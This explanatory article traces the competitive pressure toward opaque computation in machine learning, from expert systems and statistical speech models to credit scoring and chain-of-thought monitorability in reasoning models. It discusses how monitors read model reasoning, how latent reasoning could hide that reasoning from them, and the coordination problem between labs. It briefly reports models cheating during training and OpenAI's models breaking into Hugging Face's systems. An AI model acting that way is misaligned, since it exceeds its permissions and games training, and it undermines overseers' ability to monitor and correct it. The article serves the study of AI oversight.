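# Competitive pressure toward opaque but cheaper computation in machine learning, from expert systems to reasoning models

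## What readable and opaque computation are, and why competition can favour the opaque kind

In machine learning, programs take their behaviour from examples instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote line by line. Some of these programs are much easier for a person to follow than others. A nurse can check a ten-point scorecard with a pencil, but nobody can check a large language model that way, because this kind of system, used in chatbots, produces text piece by piece through billions of multiplications. Several times since the 1970s, developers have replaced readable methods with ones that were harder to read but cheaper or more accurate. In the 2020s, the same prospect arose for the written reasoning that the most advanced language models produce before they answer.

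An *interpretable method* has steps that a competent person can follow and check. *Opaque computation* has intermediate steps that are numbers people cannot read directly.

### One loan decision, made twice

Suppose a lender decides on loans using two facts about each applicant: how many payments they missed in the past year and how many full years they have been in their current job. The lender could write five rules and apply the first one that fits.

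1. Three or more missed payments: refuse.
2. No missed payments: approve.
3. Five or more years in the job: approve.
4. One missed payment and two or more years in the job: approve.
5. Anyone else: refuse.

The lender could also use a neural network, a program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the tiny network below, each of three units computes a weighted sum of the two facts, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. A second weighted sum combines the three units' results into a score, and the lender approves any applicant whose score is above zero.

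| | Weight on missed payments | Weight on years in job | Constant | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Unit B | 1.71 | 0.34 | 0.20 | −2.00 |
| Unit C | −0.16 | 0.80 | −4.80 | −1.25 |
| Score | | | 1.20 | |

An applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job fits none of the first four rules, so rule 5 applies and the lender refuses. In the network, unit A comes to 4.70, unit B to 4.64, and unit C to −2.72, which becomes zero. The score is 1.40 × 4.70 − 2.00 × 4.64 + 1.20 = −1.50, so the lender refuses again. The two methods give the same decision for every possible applicant.

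They differ in what a person can learn from them. An applicant who reads rule 3 learns at once that two more years in the job would have changed the outcome. The table contains the same fact, since five years would raise the score to 0.50, but the applicant would have to find it by trying different values. Unit B's value rises with missed payments and, slightly, with years of steady work, and loan officers have no name for that combination.

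Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished several meanings of a readable model. One is that a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Another is that each part has an intuitive explanation. The little network passes the first test, as the arithmetic above shows, but fails the second. Lipton also pointed out that an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still use the first test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limited the depth of its decision trees so that a person could work through one by hand.

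Modern neural networks are opaque. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of a generative system as vast matrices of billions of numbers. He compares making one to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

### Layers, tokens, passes and written reasoning

A *layer* is a group of units that work in parallel on the same inputs. Units A, B and C form one layer, and a larger network feeds the outputs of each layer into the next. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates the longest chain of steps for a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Multiplying takes one step, adding four numbers takes two (in pairs, then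 the pair of sums), and replacing negatives with zero takes one. The first layer takes two steps, the second takes four and the output takes three, so the longest chain has nine. For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the same method gives upper limits between 4,490 and 11,662 steps.

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. The model converts each input token into a list of numbers and produces its output one token at a time.

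A *forward pass* is one run of the computation from the input through all the layers to the output. In a language model, each pass yields one token, which the software adds to the text before starting another pass on the result. The numbers inside a pass, which researchers call activations, are the opaque part.

A *chain of thought* is the text that a language model writes for itself while working toward an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can get back to an early layer only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps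 has to pass through the text at some point. People can usually read that text because the model learned its language from human writing. However, the text may not be a full record, since some reasoning may stay in the activations, and its wording may drift away from ordinary English. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the leading AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the text only as "often meaningfully correlated" with the model's high-level reasoning.

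*Opaque serial depth* measures the unwritten part of a model's computation as the length of the longest chain that does not pass through readable text. Deciding what counts as readable is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise technical definition exists and offer two tests: whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point in the computation, and whether training pushed that point toward human-like text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed standard that an outsider can apply before training begins, based on the model's design, training recipe and planned use.

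Developers can deliberately lengthen the part of a model's computation that isn't written out. *Latent reasoning*, nicknamed "neuralese", is multi-step reasoning carried in a model's internal numbers instead of in written text. *Recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, is a step toward this. The model runs the same layers several times before writing its next token.

Safety researchers want the written text to make models monitorable. *Monitorability* is the degree to which an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as intended harm, from what they can observe of the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that this depends on the observer as well as the model, since a more capable monitor can learn more from the same text.

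### Readable to whom?

Whether a computation is readable also depends on who is trying to read it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. Three matter most for the history that follows, and the paper illustrates them with a loan decision. They are the builder (the lender or its software supplier), the person affected by the decision (the applicant), and the outside examiner (the financial regulator). The builder wants to find faults and improve performance, while the applicant wants to know why the loan was refused and how to change that. Their interests can conflict, because a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. A lender could therefore keep the five rules above secret, and the method would be fully readable to the lender but not at all to the applicant.

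Language models show the same split. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries of the chain of thought, while Anthropic's interface could return the raw text, a summary or nothing. Google displayed the full text in its own console but withheld it from customers' programs. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention two reasons for withholding the raw text. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and government bodies. Several developers have already given the evaluation group METR raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment.

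Making the raw reasoning public might even backfire. Korbak and colleagues worry that if customers could read it, the company would come under pressure to train it to look respectable, which would make it less informative to the company's own monitors. They don't recommend for or against making it public.

A model's builders can read the text it writes but very little of the rest of its computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its old aim of fully understanding models, toward work with nearer-term safety uses. One reason is that newer models do more computation without writing it down. But opacity depends on the available tools, and Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate internal numbers into text. Unlike a written rule, such a translation must itself be checked for accuracy.

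### Three kinds of cheapness

People who call a method cheaper may mean any of three things.

Calling opaque computation cheaper may mean that it costs less to build and maintain. The lender's rules need somebody who understands lending to write them, and to revise them when customers or the economy change. The network needs a file of past loans and a training run, and updating it takes a new file and another run. Where records are plentiful and experts are expensive, the lower cost alone can be enough reason to choose the network.

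They may mean that it costs less to run, which for a trained model is its *inference cost*. In the toy example, the opaque network costs more to run, because it needs nine multiplications plus the additions per applicant, while the rule list needs at most five comparisons. With language models, the pressure on readable text comes from the running cost. Each token of written reasoning takes a forward pass, and the company pays for it on every question from every customer. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that this technique reduces the computing needed per prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

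"Cheaper" computation can also mean more accuracy for the same money. Hashim describes the commercial appeal of recurrent depth this way, as more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. A company that finds a more efficient method can lower its bill, improve its answers, or do some of each, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which it did. If an opaque method cost at least as much as the readable one it replaced, and buyers chose it because it made fewer mistakes, then cost pressure doesn't explain why the readable method lost.

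### Why a firm may not stay readable on its own

If two companies sell similar language models and both learn that moving the reasoning out of text would cut their running costs by a third, the one that switches can undercut the other. Customers compare prices and answers, and they do not see the lost text or do not much care about it. The company that keeps its reasoning readable bears the whole extra cost, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. They get early warning of systems that misbehave, evidence after an accident, and a public record of where the technology is heading.

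This is a coordination problem, and *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes it in similar terms. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models monitorable, but each may stop doing so for fear that competitors will overtake it. This can happen even if every company values readability. According to Davies and Bearman, most leading developers appear to value it but hesitate to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that their rivals will do the same. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were also less troubled by Astra itself than by the precedent it might set for other companies.

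Developers get some of the benefit of readable computation themselves. They read chains of thought to catch cheating during training and to find broken tests. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened. A company therefore has selfish reasons to keep some readability, but the amount that serves its own interests is less than the amount that would be best for everyone.

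The *monitorability tax* is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. In OpenAI's example, a developer can run a large model that writes little reasoning or a smaller model that writes more. The smaller model can reach comparable ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. The developer can also accept slightly worse answers instead. Delaney and colleagues weigh the tax against the benefit to society, because the balance determines what kind of coordination is needed. If the tax is low, companies might agree among themselves to accept it. If it is high, a law or an international agreement might be needed, because a voluntary agreement is harder to keep when companies earn more by breaking it.

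No one knows how much efficiency a full move to latent reasoning would gain. The companion post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's writers, describes an informal poll of technical safety people. Their median guess was a tenfold gain by the time AI reaches general human ability, though respondents disagreed enormously. The post's writer suspects that coordination could not hold developers back if the gain were above roughly threefold.

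Competition does not inherently favour opaque computation. Written reasoning spread because it made models more capable, and it also happened to be readable. A rival can gain an advantage by replacing a readable method with an opaque one only if the opaque method is cheaper or better, and only if no customer, court or regulator insists on being able to read it. Whether those conditions held has to be settled case by case, mainly by asking four questions: how readable the old method was in practice, at the scale people used it and to which readers; what the new method saved in building or running; whether cost or accuracy drove the change; and what slowed or stopped it.

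## From hand-written rules to learned models, 1970s to 1990s

Many of the best-known artificial intelligence programs of the 1970s and early 1980s were *expert systems*, which apply if-then rules that programmers write using experts' knowledge. Researchers at Stanford University began building one, MYCIN, in 1972. A doctor answered its questions about a patient with a serious infection, and the program identified the likely bacteria and recommended drugs.

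### How MYCIN reasoned and answered "why"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity, then treated each unsettled condition in those rules as a new goal. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes part of a MYCIN consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The question comes from MYCIN's Rule 037. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

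The .8 is a *certainty factor*, which expresses how strongly an expert would believe the conclusion if every condition were definitely true. When any condition was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied this factor by the certainty of the least certain one. In this consultation, another rule had given the finding about oxygen a certainty of .8, so if the doctor answered that the infection came from outside the hospital, Rule 037 would support its conclusion with .8 × .8 = .64. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with .5, the total would rise to .64 + .5 × (1 − .64) = .82. Further supporting evidence could raise the total toward 1 but not above it.

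The doctor in the example typed WHY instead of answering the question. MYCIN displayed a message that the answer would help determine the organism's category, followed by the three conditions already established, the one still missing, and the conclusion that would follow if it were met. Typing WHY again brought up the next rule up the chain, which used the category to find the organism's identity. The doctor could also type HOW to see how any condition had been established. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN displayed the rule behind it, and for the stain it showed that the doctor had supplied the result at question 11.

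These explanations took little work to produce. The programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts and written an English template for each part, so the program could translate any rule into English. Beyond that, it needed only a log of the rules it had tried. The explanations used the same rules that had produced the advice, so nobody had to check whether they matched the computation.

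But a doctor could follow a rule without learning the reason for it. In 1975 William Clancey, new to the project, wrote an essay on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule was not to give young children the antibiotic tetracycline, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The drug can discolour developing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition. His later paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argued that people could understand and modify such rules more easily if the programmers also wrote down the medical justification and the strategy behind the order of the questions.

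### A good result that did not lead to use

MYCIN's advice was as good as a specialist's in the one area where researchers tested it blind. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated them without knowing that a program had produced any.

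The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN also never missed a treatable infection. It led the best faculty member by only 52 favourable ratings to 50, on ten cases, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN was as good as a specialist than that it was superior to one. The specialists also often disagreed with one another. For one patient, four of the eight chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four rejected that prescription because they would have added a second drug.

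Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, and what its legal implications were. MYCIN never went into routine use, so no cheaper or more opaque program displaced it from hospitals. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions on a terminal connected to a research computer, when hospitals kept most of their records on paper, and the program covered only a few kinds of infection. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described much the same problem with an early program for interpreting oil-well data, writing that a system which slows the expert down "has only negative value".

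### R1/XCON and the price of keeping rules current

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had more success with R1, which it renamed XCON. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. Technical editors had to check each one for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went in the cabinets. DEC had tried three times to automate this work with conventional programs before R1, which used a more readable method, succeeded. Bobrow and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to how hard it was to understand how the pieces of those programs interacted, which made the programs hard to change.

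John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a 250-rule prototype in about three person-months. In the autumn of 1979, six DEC experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The project had taken less than one person-year by then, according to McDermott's account in *The Formative Years*.

Turning it into a dependable product took far more work. Between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders processed, although some were about input errors or misunderstandings. DEC set up a group of 12 people, five of whom maintained the rules and needed about three months each to become proficient in the programming language. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, reports that about a year passed before the company could take over maintenance from the university. By 1986 the work had taken more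 than 50 person-years.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites some later estimates that the total reached 6,000 rules, and DEC's own estimate that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed every year. If the changes were spread evenly over 6,000 rules, the staff would have had to revise 10 to 12 rules every working day to keep up with DEC's catalogue.

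The expense was apparently worth it. By 1986 XCON configured over 97% of orders for the VAX-11 computers it had started with, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*, put the saving at $25 million a year. The payback and savings figures are both second-hand, but DEC kept paying for the maintenance, which suggests that the benefit was real.

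### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines knowledge engineering as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. Getting that knowledge out of experts and into rules was slow, and people in the field came to call this the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*.

McDermott's account shows why it took so long. Experts could not list in advance everything R1 needed to know, but they could recognise a wrong configuration. So he ran orders through the program, showed the results to experts, and wrote new rules from what they told him about each mistake. Handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts swore they had told him everything about two parts of the job, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. The experts were wrong, and his team later replaced the procedures with rules.

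Even a willing expert could mislead the builders. The team behind the oil-well program discovered late in development that the expert who supplied the first rules worked in a very different style from others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to watch experts solve real problems instead of asking them to describe their methods, and to expect to discard nearly all of the first prototype's code.

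DEC might in principle have avoided the interviews by training a model on a large file of correct past configurations. But the catalogue changed so quickly that many of the old examples would soon have been out of date. A new component also has no past orders for a model to learn from, whereas an engineer can write a rule for it on the day it goes on sale.

### Were thousands of rules still readable?

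Each of XCON's rules remained short enough to read, but the way they interacted caused trouble. When several rules fitted the same situation, the system's programming language generally applied the most specific one. Suppose one rule puts a certain circuit board in the next free slot, and an engineer adds another that reserves a particular slot for it whenever the order includes a second cabinet. The older rule's wording has not changed, but the rule no longer describes what happens to orders with two cabinets. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* says that developers could add rules to such systems very easily, but that each addition invariably affected the system's existing performance.

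A typical configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. Checking the reasoning from start to finish meant following all of them. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in 1980, they cut it from about 750 rules to 500 even though the new version could do more, mostly by removing redundant rules and finding simpler strategies. McDermott explained that a program that grows one correction at a time becomes convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. Later, no single maintainer could master all the product knowledge, so DEC divided the rules into modules to let people specialise.

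A maintainer of XCON could trace a misplaced part to a particular rule and fix that rule, which nobody could have done with a table of neural-network weights. But no single person could read all the rules and reliably predict what the whole system would do with an unfamiliar order. This fits Lipton's remark that an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact network. XCON had already lost much of its readability by the time a less readable method might have competed to replace it.

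### The statistical turn at IBM

Speech was harder to capture in rules, because people understand it without knowing how they do it. In the early 1970s, many researchers tried to write down what phoneticians and linguists knew about sounds and grammar. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972, led a group there that instead estimated probabilities from recordings and text.

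The group's main tool was the *hidden Markov model*, which represents a word as a chain of states, each covering a short stretch of sound. Each state has one set of probabilities for the acoustic patterns it may produce and another for which state comes next. The states are called "hidden" because the program receives only the acoustic patterns and has to infer the states from them. A training algorithm adjusts the probabilities to fit transcribed recordings of speech, without anyone having to mark where each sound begins and ends.

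To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words *W* that best account for the sound *A*, by making this product as large as possible:

P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*)

The first term is the probability that somebody would say those words, which IBM estimated by counting short word sequences in large collections of text. The second is the probability that the words would produce the sound. "Two tickets" and "to tickets" sound the same, so the second term cannot separate them. The first term is higher for "two tickets" because it is much more common in text, so the system chooses it without using any rule about numerals or prepositions.

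By the later 1980s IBM's experimental dictation system, Tangora, could recognise 20,000 words if the speaker had first trained it and paused briefly after each word. Jelinek remarked, in a line quoted in several wordings, that the recogniser improved every time a linguist left the group. Learned models improved accuracy as well as saving labour, and they needed a great deal of computing.

Some of the same researchers then applied this approach to translation, in a system called Candide. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues treated a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one and searched for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. They estimated the probabilities from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which exist in both languages. The Canadian state had already paid for the translations, so IBM got the translators' expertise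 for almost nothing.

Parts of such a system are easy to read. The 1990 paper prints tables of the program's probabilities for translating individual English words into French. For "hear", it gave "bravo" a probability of .992, because Canadian members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in English and "Bravo!" in French. A reader can spot that oddity at once and guess its source. It is much harder to work out why the program ranked one whole sentence above another, because the ranking depended on multiplying an enormous number of small probabilities.

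*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger and colleagues, 1994) reports a 1993 US government evaluation that compared Candide, a statistical system, with Systran, a commercial system developed by hand since the 1960s. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored higher for fluency (.580 against .540) but lower for conveying the meaning of the original (.670 against .743). Within a few years, a small group had come close to matching decades of rule-writing. This is good evidence that the statistical method took less work to build, but weaker evidence that it was more accurate at the time. Statistical translation later overtook rule-based translation, before neural networks replaced it in the 2010s.

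### NETtalk and DECtalk

The best-known early contest between rules and a neural network was over turning written English into speech. DECtalk, which DEC began selling in the mid-1980s, looked up common words in a pronouncing dictionary and applied hand-written rules to the rest. It drew on many years of research by Dennis Klatt and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described their alternative, NETtalk, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). The network took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 80 units between input and output and 18,629 adjustable weights, initially set at random. A training procedure compared each output with the correct sound and changed the weights slightly to reduce the error. Recordings made during training progressed from babble to intelligible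 speech and made the network famous.

After training on 1,024 words of transcribed conversation, NETtalk predicted the right sound for 95% of the letters in that text and 78% in a new passage from the same speaker. At 78% per letter, a five-letter word would come out entirely right only about 29% of the time if errors were independent (0.78 to the fifth power). Training on a large dictionary improved the results, but NETtalk remained a research demonstration, while DECtalk was a working product.

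NETtalk took less labour than DECtalk, but popular accounts that compare a few months' work with years overstate the difference. NETtalk learned only one stage of the job, converting letters to speech sounds, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg played its output through DECtalk's own synthesiser. Nobody had to write the rules for that conversion, but people still had to supply correct examples by transcribing the training text and matching each letter to a sound.

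*Evaluating the Pronunciation Component of Text-to-Speech Systems for English* (Damper and colleagues, 1999) made a more even comparison by testing several methods on the same list of words. A published set of hand-written rules pronounced about 26% of the words correctly, and a network similar to NETtalk about 46%. The most accurate method, which was not a neural network, pieced together pronunciations from similar words in a dictionary and reached about 72%. The rules dated from the 1970s and were not DECtalk's, so the test does not settle how DECtalk compared with NETtalk, but it does show that learned methods were more accurate by the end of the century.

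NETtalk was less readable than the rules, but by grouping the patterns of activity in its middle layer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that it handled vowels and consonants in clearly different ways. A phonetician would recognise this distinction but could not have used it to correct a single mispronounced word, whereas an engineer could correct one in DECtalk by adding an entry to its dictionary.

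### Did neural networks displace expert systems?

Neural networks probably did not drive out expert systems, though people often say they drove out rule-based systems in general. The commercial boom in expert systems faded in the late 1980s and early 1990s. At that time neural networks could read handwritten digits and pronounce words tolerably well, but they could not configure a computer or choose an antibiotic nearly as reliably as the best rule systems.

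Much of the trouble with expert systems came from maintenance, which Polit thought was probably their largest cost. XCON was a success and had a wealthy owner, but many other projects never became operational. In 1987 Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described their system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to do so. They probably understated the number, since Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported around the same time that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 knowledge systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990.

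Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on cases slightly outside what their builders had foreseen. MYCIN had no model of how the body works, so it had no other way to reason about a case when its rules did not fit. Bobrow and colleagues warned that the explicit knowledge in such systems often did not specify its limits, and they called tasks that depend on common sense a "tar pit".

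Much of the early industry relied on expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most artificial intelligence researchers used. When ordinary workstations and personal computers became fast enough to do the same work for less, the market for Lisp machines collapsed and brought down many of the suppliers. The cost pressure fell on the machines rather than the rules, and cheaper hardware helped rules to spread. Du Pont's manager attributed the company's rapid expansion to the arrival of affordable tools on personal computers.

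The popular account is partly true. The consultant Paul Harmon (2017) recalls in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?* that by the end of the 1980s most researchers had turned from rules to approaches that offered better chances of learning. In speech recognition and translation, learned models replaced hand-written rules because they were cheaper to build and eventually more accurate. But the first to do so were statistical models like IBM's, which neural networks later replaced.

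In product configuration, companies often replaced one readable method with another. DEC began rewriting XCON in a new rule language that was meant to be easier to maintain. When AT&T built its own configurator for telephone equipment, Wright and colleagues knew about DEC's difficulties, and some of AT&T's products changed at a similar pace. The team chose a language in which engineers describe products and the software checks the descriptions for contradictions. With a little help, AT&T's product experts could read the result. An order specification that used to take seven to fourteen days could go to the factory at the push of a button.

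Rules are also still used in business software, though usually not under the name of artificial intelligence. Fair Isaac, better known for credit scorecards, eventually came to own the expert-system supplier Neuron Data, and Software Memories' *AI memories* connects that purchase with the later promotion of "rules engines" to businesses. The software company Tacton still advertises rule-based logic for product configuration, saying it ensures that every configuration is valid and can be manufactured. A factory cannot build an order that is only nearly correct, so customers in this market have a reason to pay for explicit rules.

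## Where readable models survived: credit scoring, medicine and the dispute over accuracy

In lending and medicine, some readable models have survived more than thirty years of competition from opaque ones. Explicit rules remain in use in factories because the answers there must be exactly valid. That isn't required in lending or medicine, where even a good loan model or risk score is often wrong about individuals, so these models survived for other reasons, which differed between the two fields.

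### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a project led from the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. They used eight methods to build models from 9,847 of the records, then tested the models on the other 4,352. Their neural network had about 600 weights and used all 46 facts recorded about each patient. The smallest model used nine facts and ten numbers.

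Cooper and colleagues used each model to pick out the patients it rated safest, then counted how many had died. Whichever model they used, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% had died, and no two models differed by more than one percentage point across the range examined. None did significantly better or worse than *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 450,000 cases, on average, to show a reliable difference from logistic regression.

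A later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), gives the neural networks a clearer lead over logistic regression. It reports an AUC of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one set of patients, and a lead of about 0.02 on the other. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who did badly as riskier than a random patient who did well, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

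The wide margin probably has more to do with one weak model than with readability. The numbers match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 other patients and predicted severe complications and intensive care as well as death. Its logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 cases but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. On the same patients, a set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 and the best neural network scored 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

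The project's rule-learning program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and one that treated asthma as a good sign could have led doctors to send home some of the patients in most danger. The 1997 paper had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which fails for patients with asthma.

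Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the neural network too, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the network might contain other patterns of the same kind that nobody had noticed, so they judged it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

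Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his co-authors gave this account two decades later. They inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern, since a more accurate model was unlikely to have missed what the rules had found. The wider worry was reasonable, though. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana described similar misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule-learning program had missed both, and his team found them only when it trained a modern readable model.

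The readable model was also more practical, though no law required the researchers to choose it. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the ideal model would be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. Few hospitals then had electronic records to feed a network, so the opaque model would have cost more to run. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to derive a rule that sorts people into five risk classes. A man starts with one point for each year of his age, and cancer adds 30 points, but asthma is not among the factors scored. Doctors still use the rule, now called the Pneumonia Severity Index.

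Financial incentives favored the most accurate model. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following their network's recommendations could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year, because a hospital stay cost about $7,500 and home treatment at most $421. They stressed that the estimate rested on unproven assumptions. A readable model that was nearly as accurate could have achieved much of the same saving.

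By 2015 Caruana's team could close most of the remaining gap with a *generalized additive model*. It gives each fact about a patient its own curve, which a doctor can inspect, and adds up the values from the curves. The team also added a few charts for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. On the original pneumonia data the model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. A doctor who saw that the asthma curve pointed the wrong way could redraw it.

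The team then applied the method to hospital readmissions, using 3,956 facts about each of 195,901 patients. It again matched the best opaque method (0.783 against 0.784), but the model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full. The team instead listed the terms that mattered most for individual patients. This made the model readable case by case but not as a whole, much like XCON with its thousands of rules.

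### Reasons for refusing credit

Unlike the pneumonia researchers, US lenders have a legal duty to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress gave applicants a right to know why they were refused. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives must be specific and the principal ones it actually relied on, so it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

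A points-based *scorecard* produces such reasons with almost no extra work. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 140 points, and the applicant scores 120.

| Factor | Points available | Applicant | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in past year | none 60, one 35, more 10 | one: 35 | 46 | 11 |
| Years in current job | five or more 45, two to four 30, fewer 15 | three: 30 | 32 | 2 |
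| Share of credit limits in use | under 30% 55, 30–69% 35, 70% or more 15 | 80%: 15 | 38 | 23 |
| Age of oldest account | ten years or more 40, three to nine 30, less 15 | twelve years: 40 | 28 | none (12 above) |
| Total | | 120 | 144 | 24 |

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, as in the table, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the stated reasons. Here the letter would cite the high share of credit limits in use and the missed payment. If the applicant paid down enough debt to bring the share below 70%, the score would rise by 20 points, to exactly 140.

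Lenders usually derive the points by rescaling the coefficients of a logistic regression. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds of repayment, a difference of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in the regression's log-odds becomes 20 points on the card.

A lender must give a short, true list of reasons for each refusal, but does not have to publish the scorecard or explain why a factor predicts repayment. The applicant in the example would therefore learn the two reasons but not that 20 points would have been enough. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A fairly opaque model can supply such a list if the lender has a reliable way of extracting the reasons from it.

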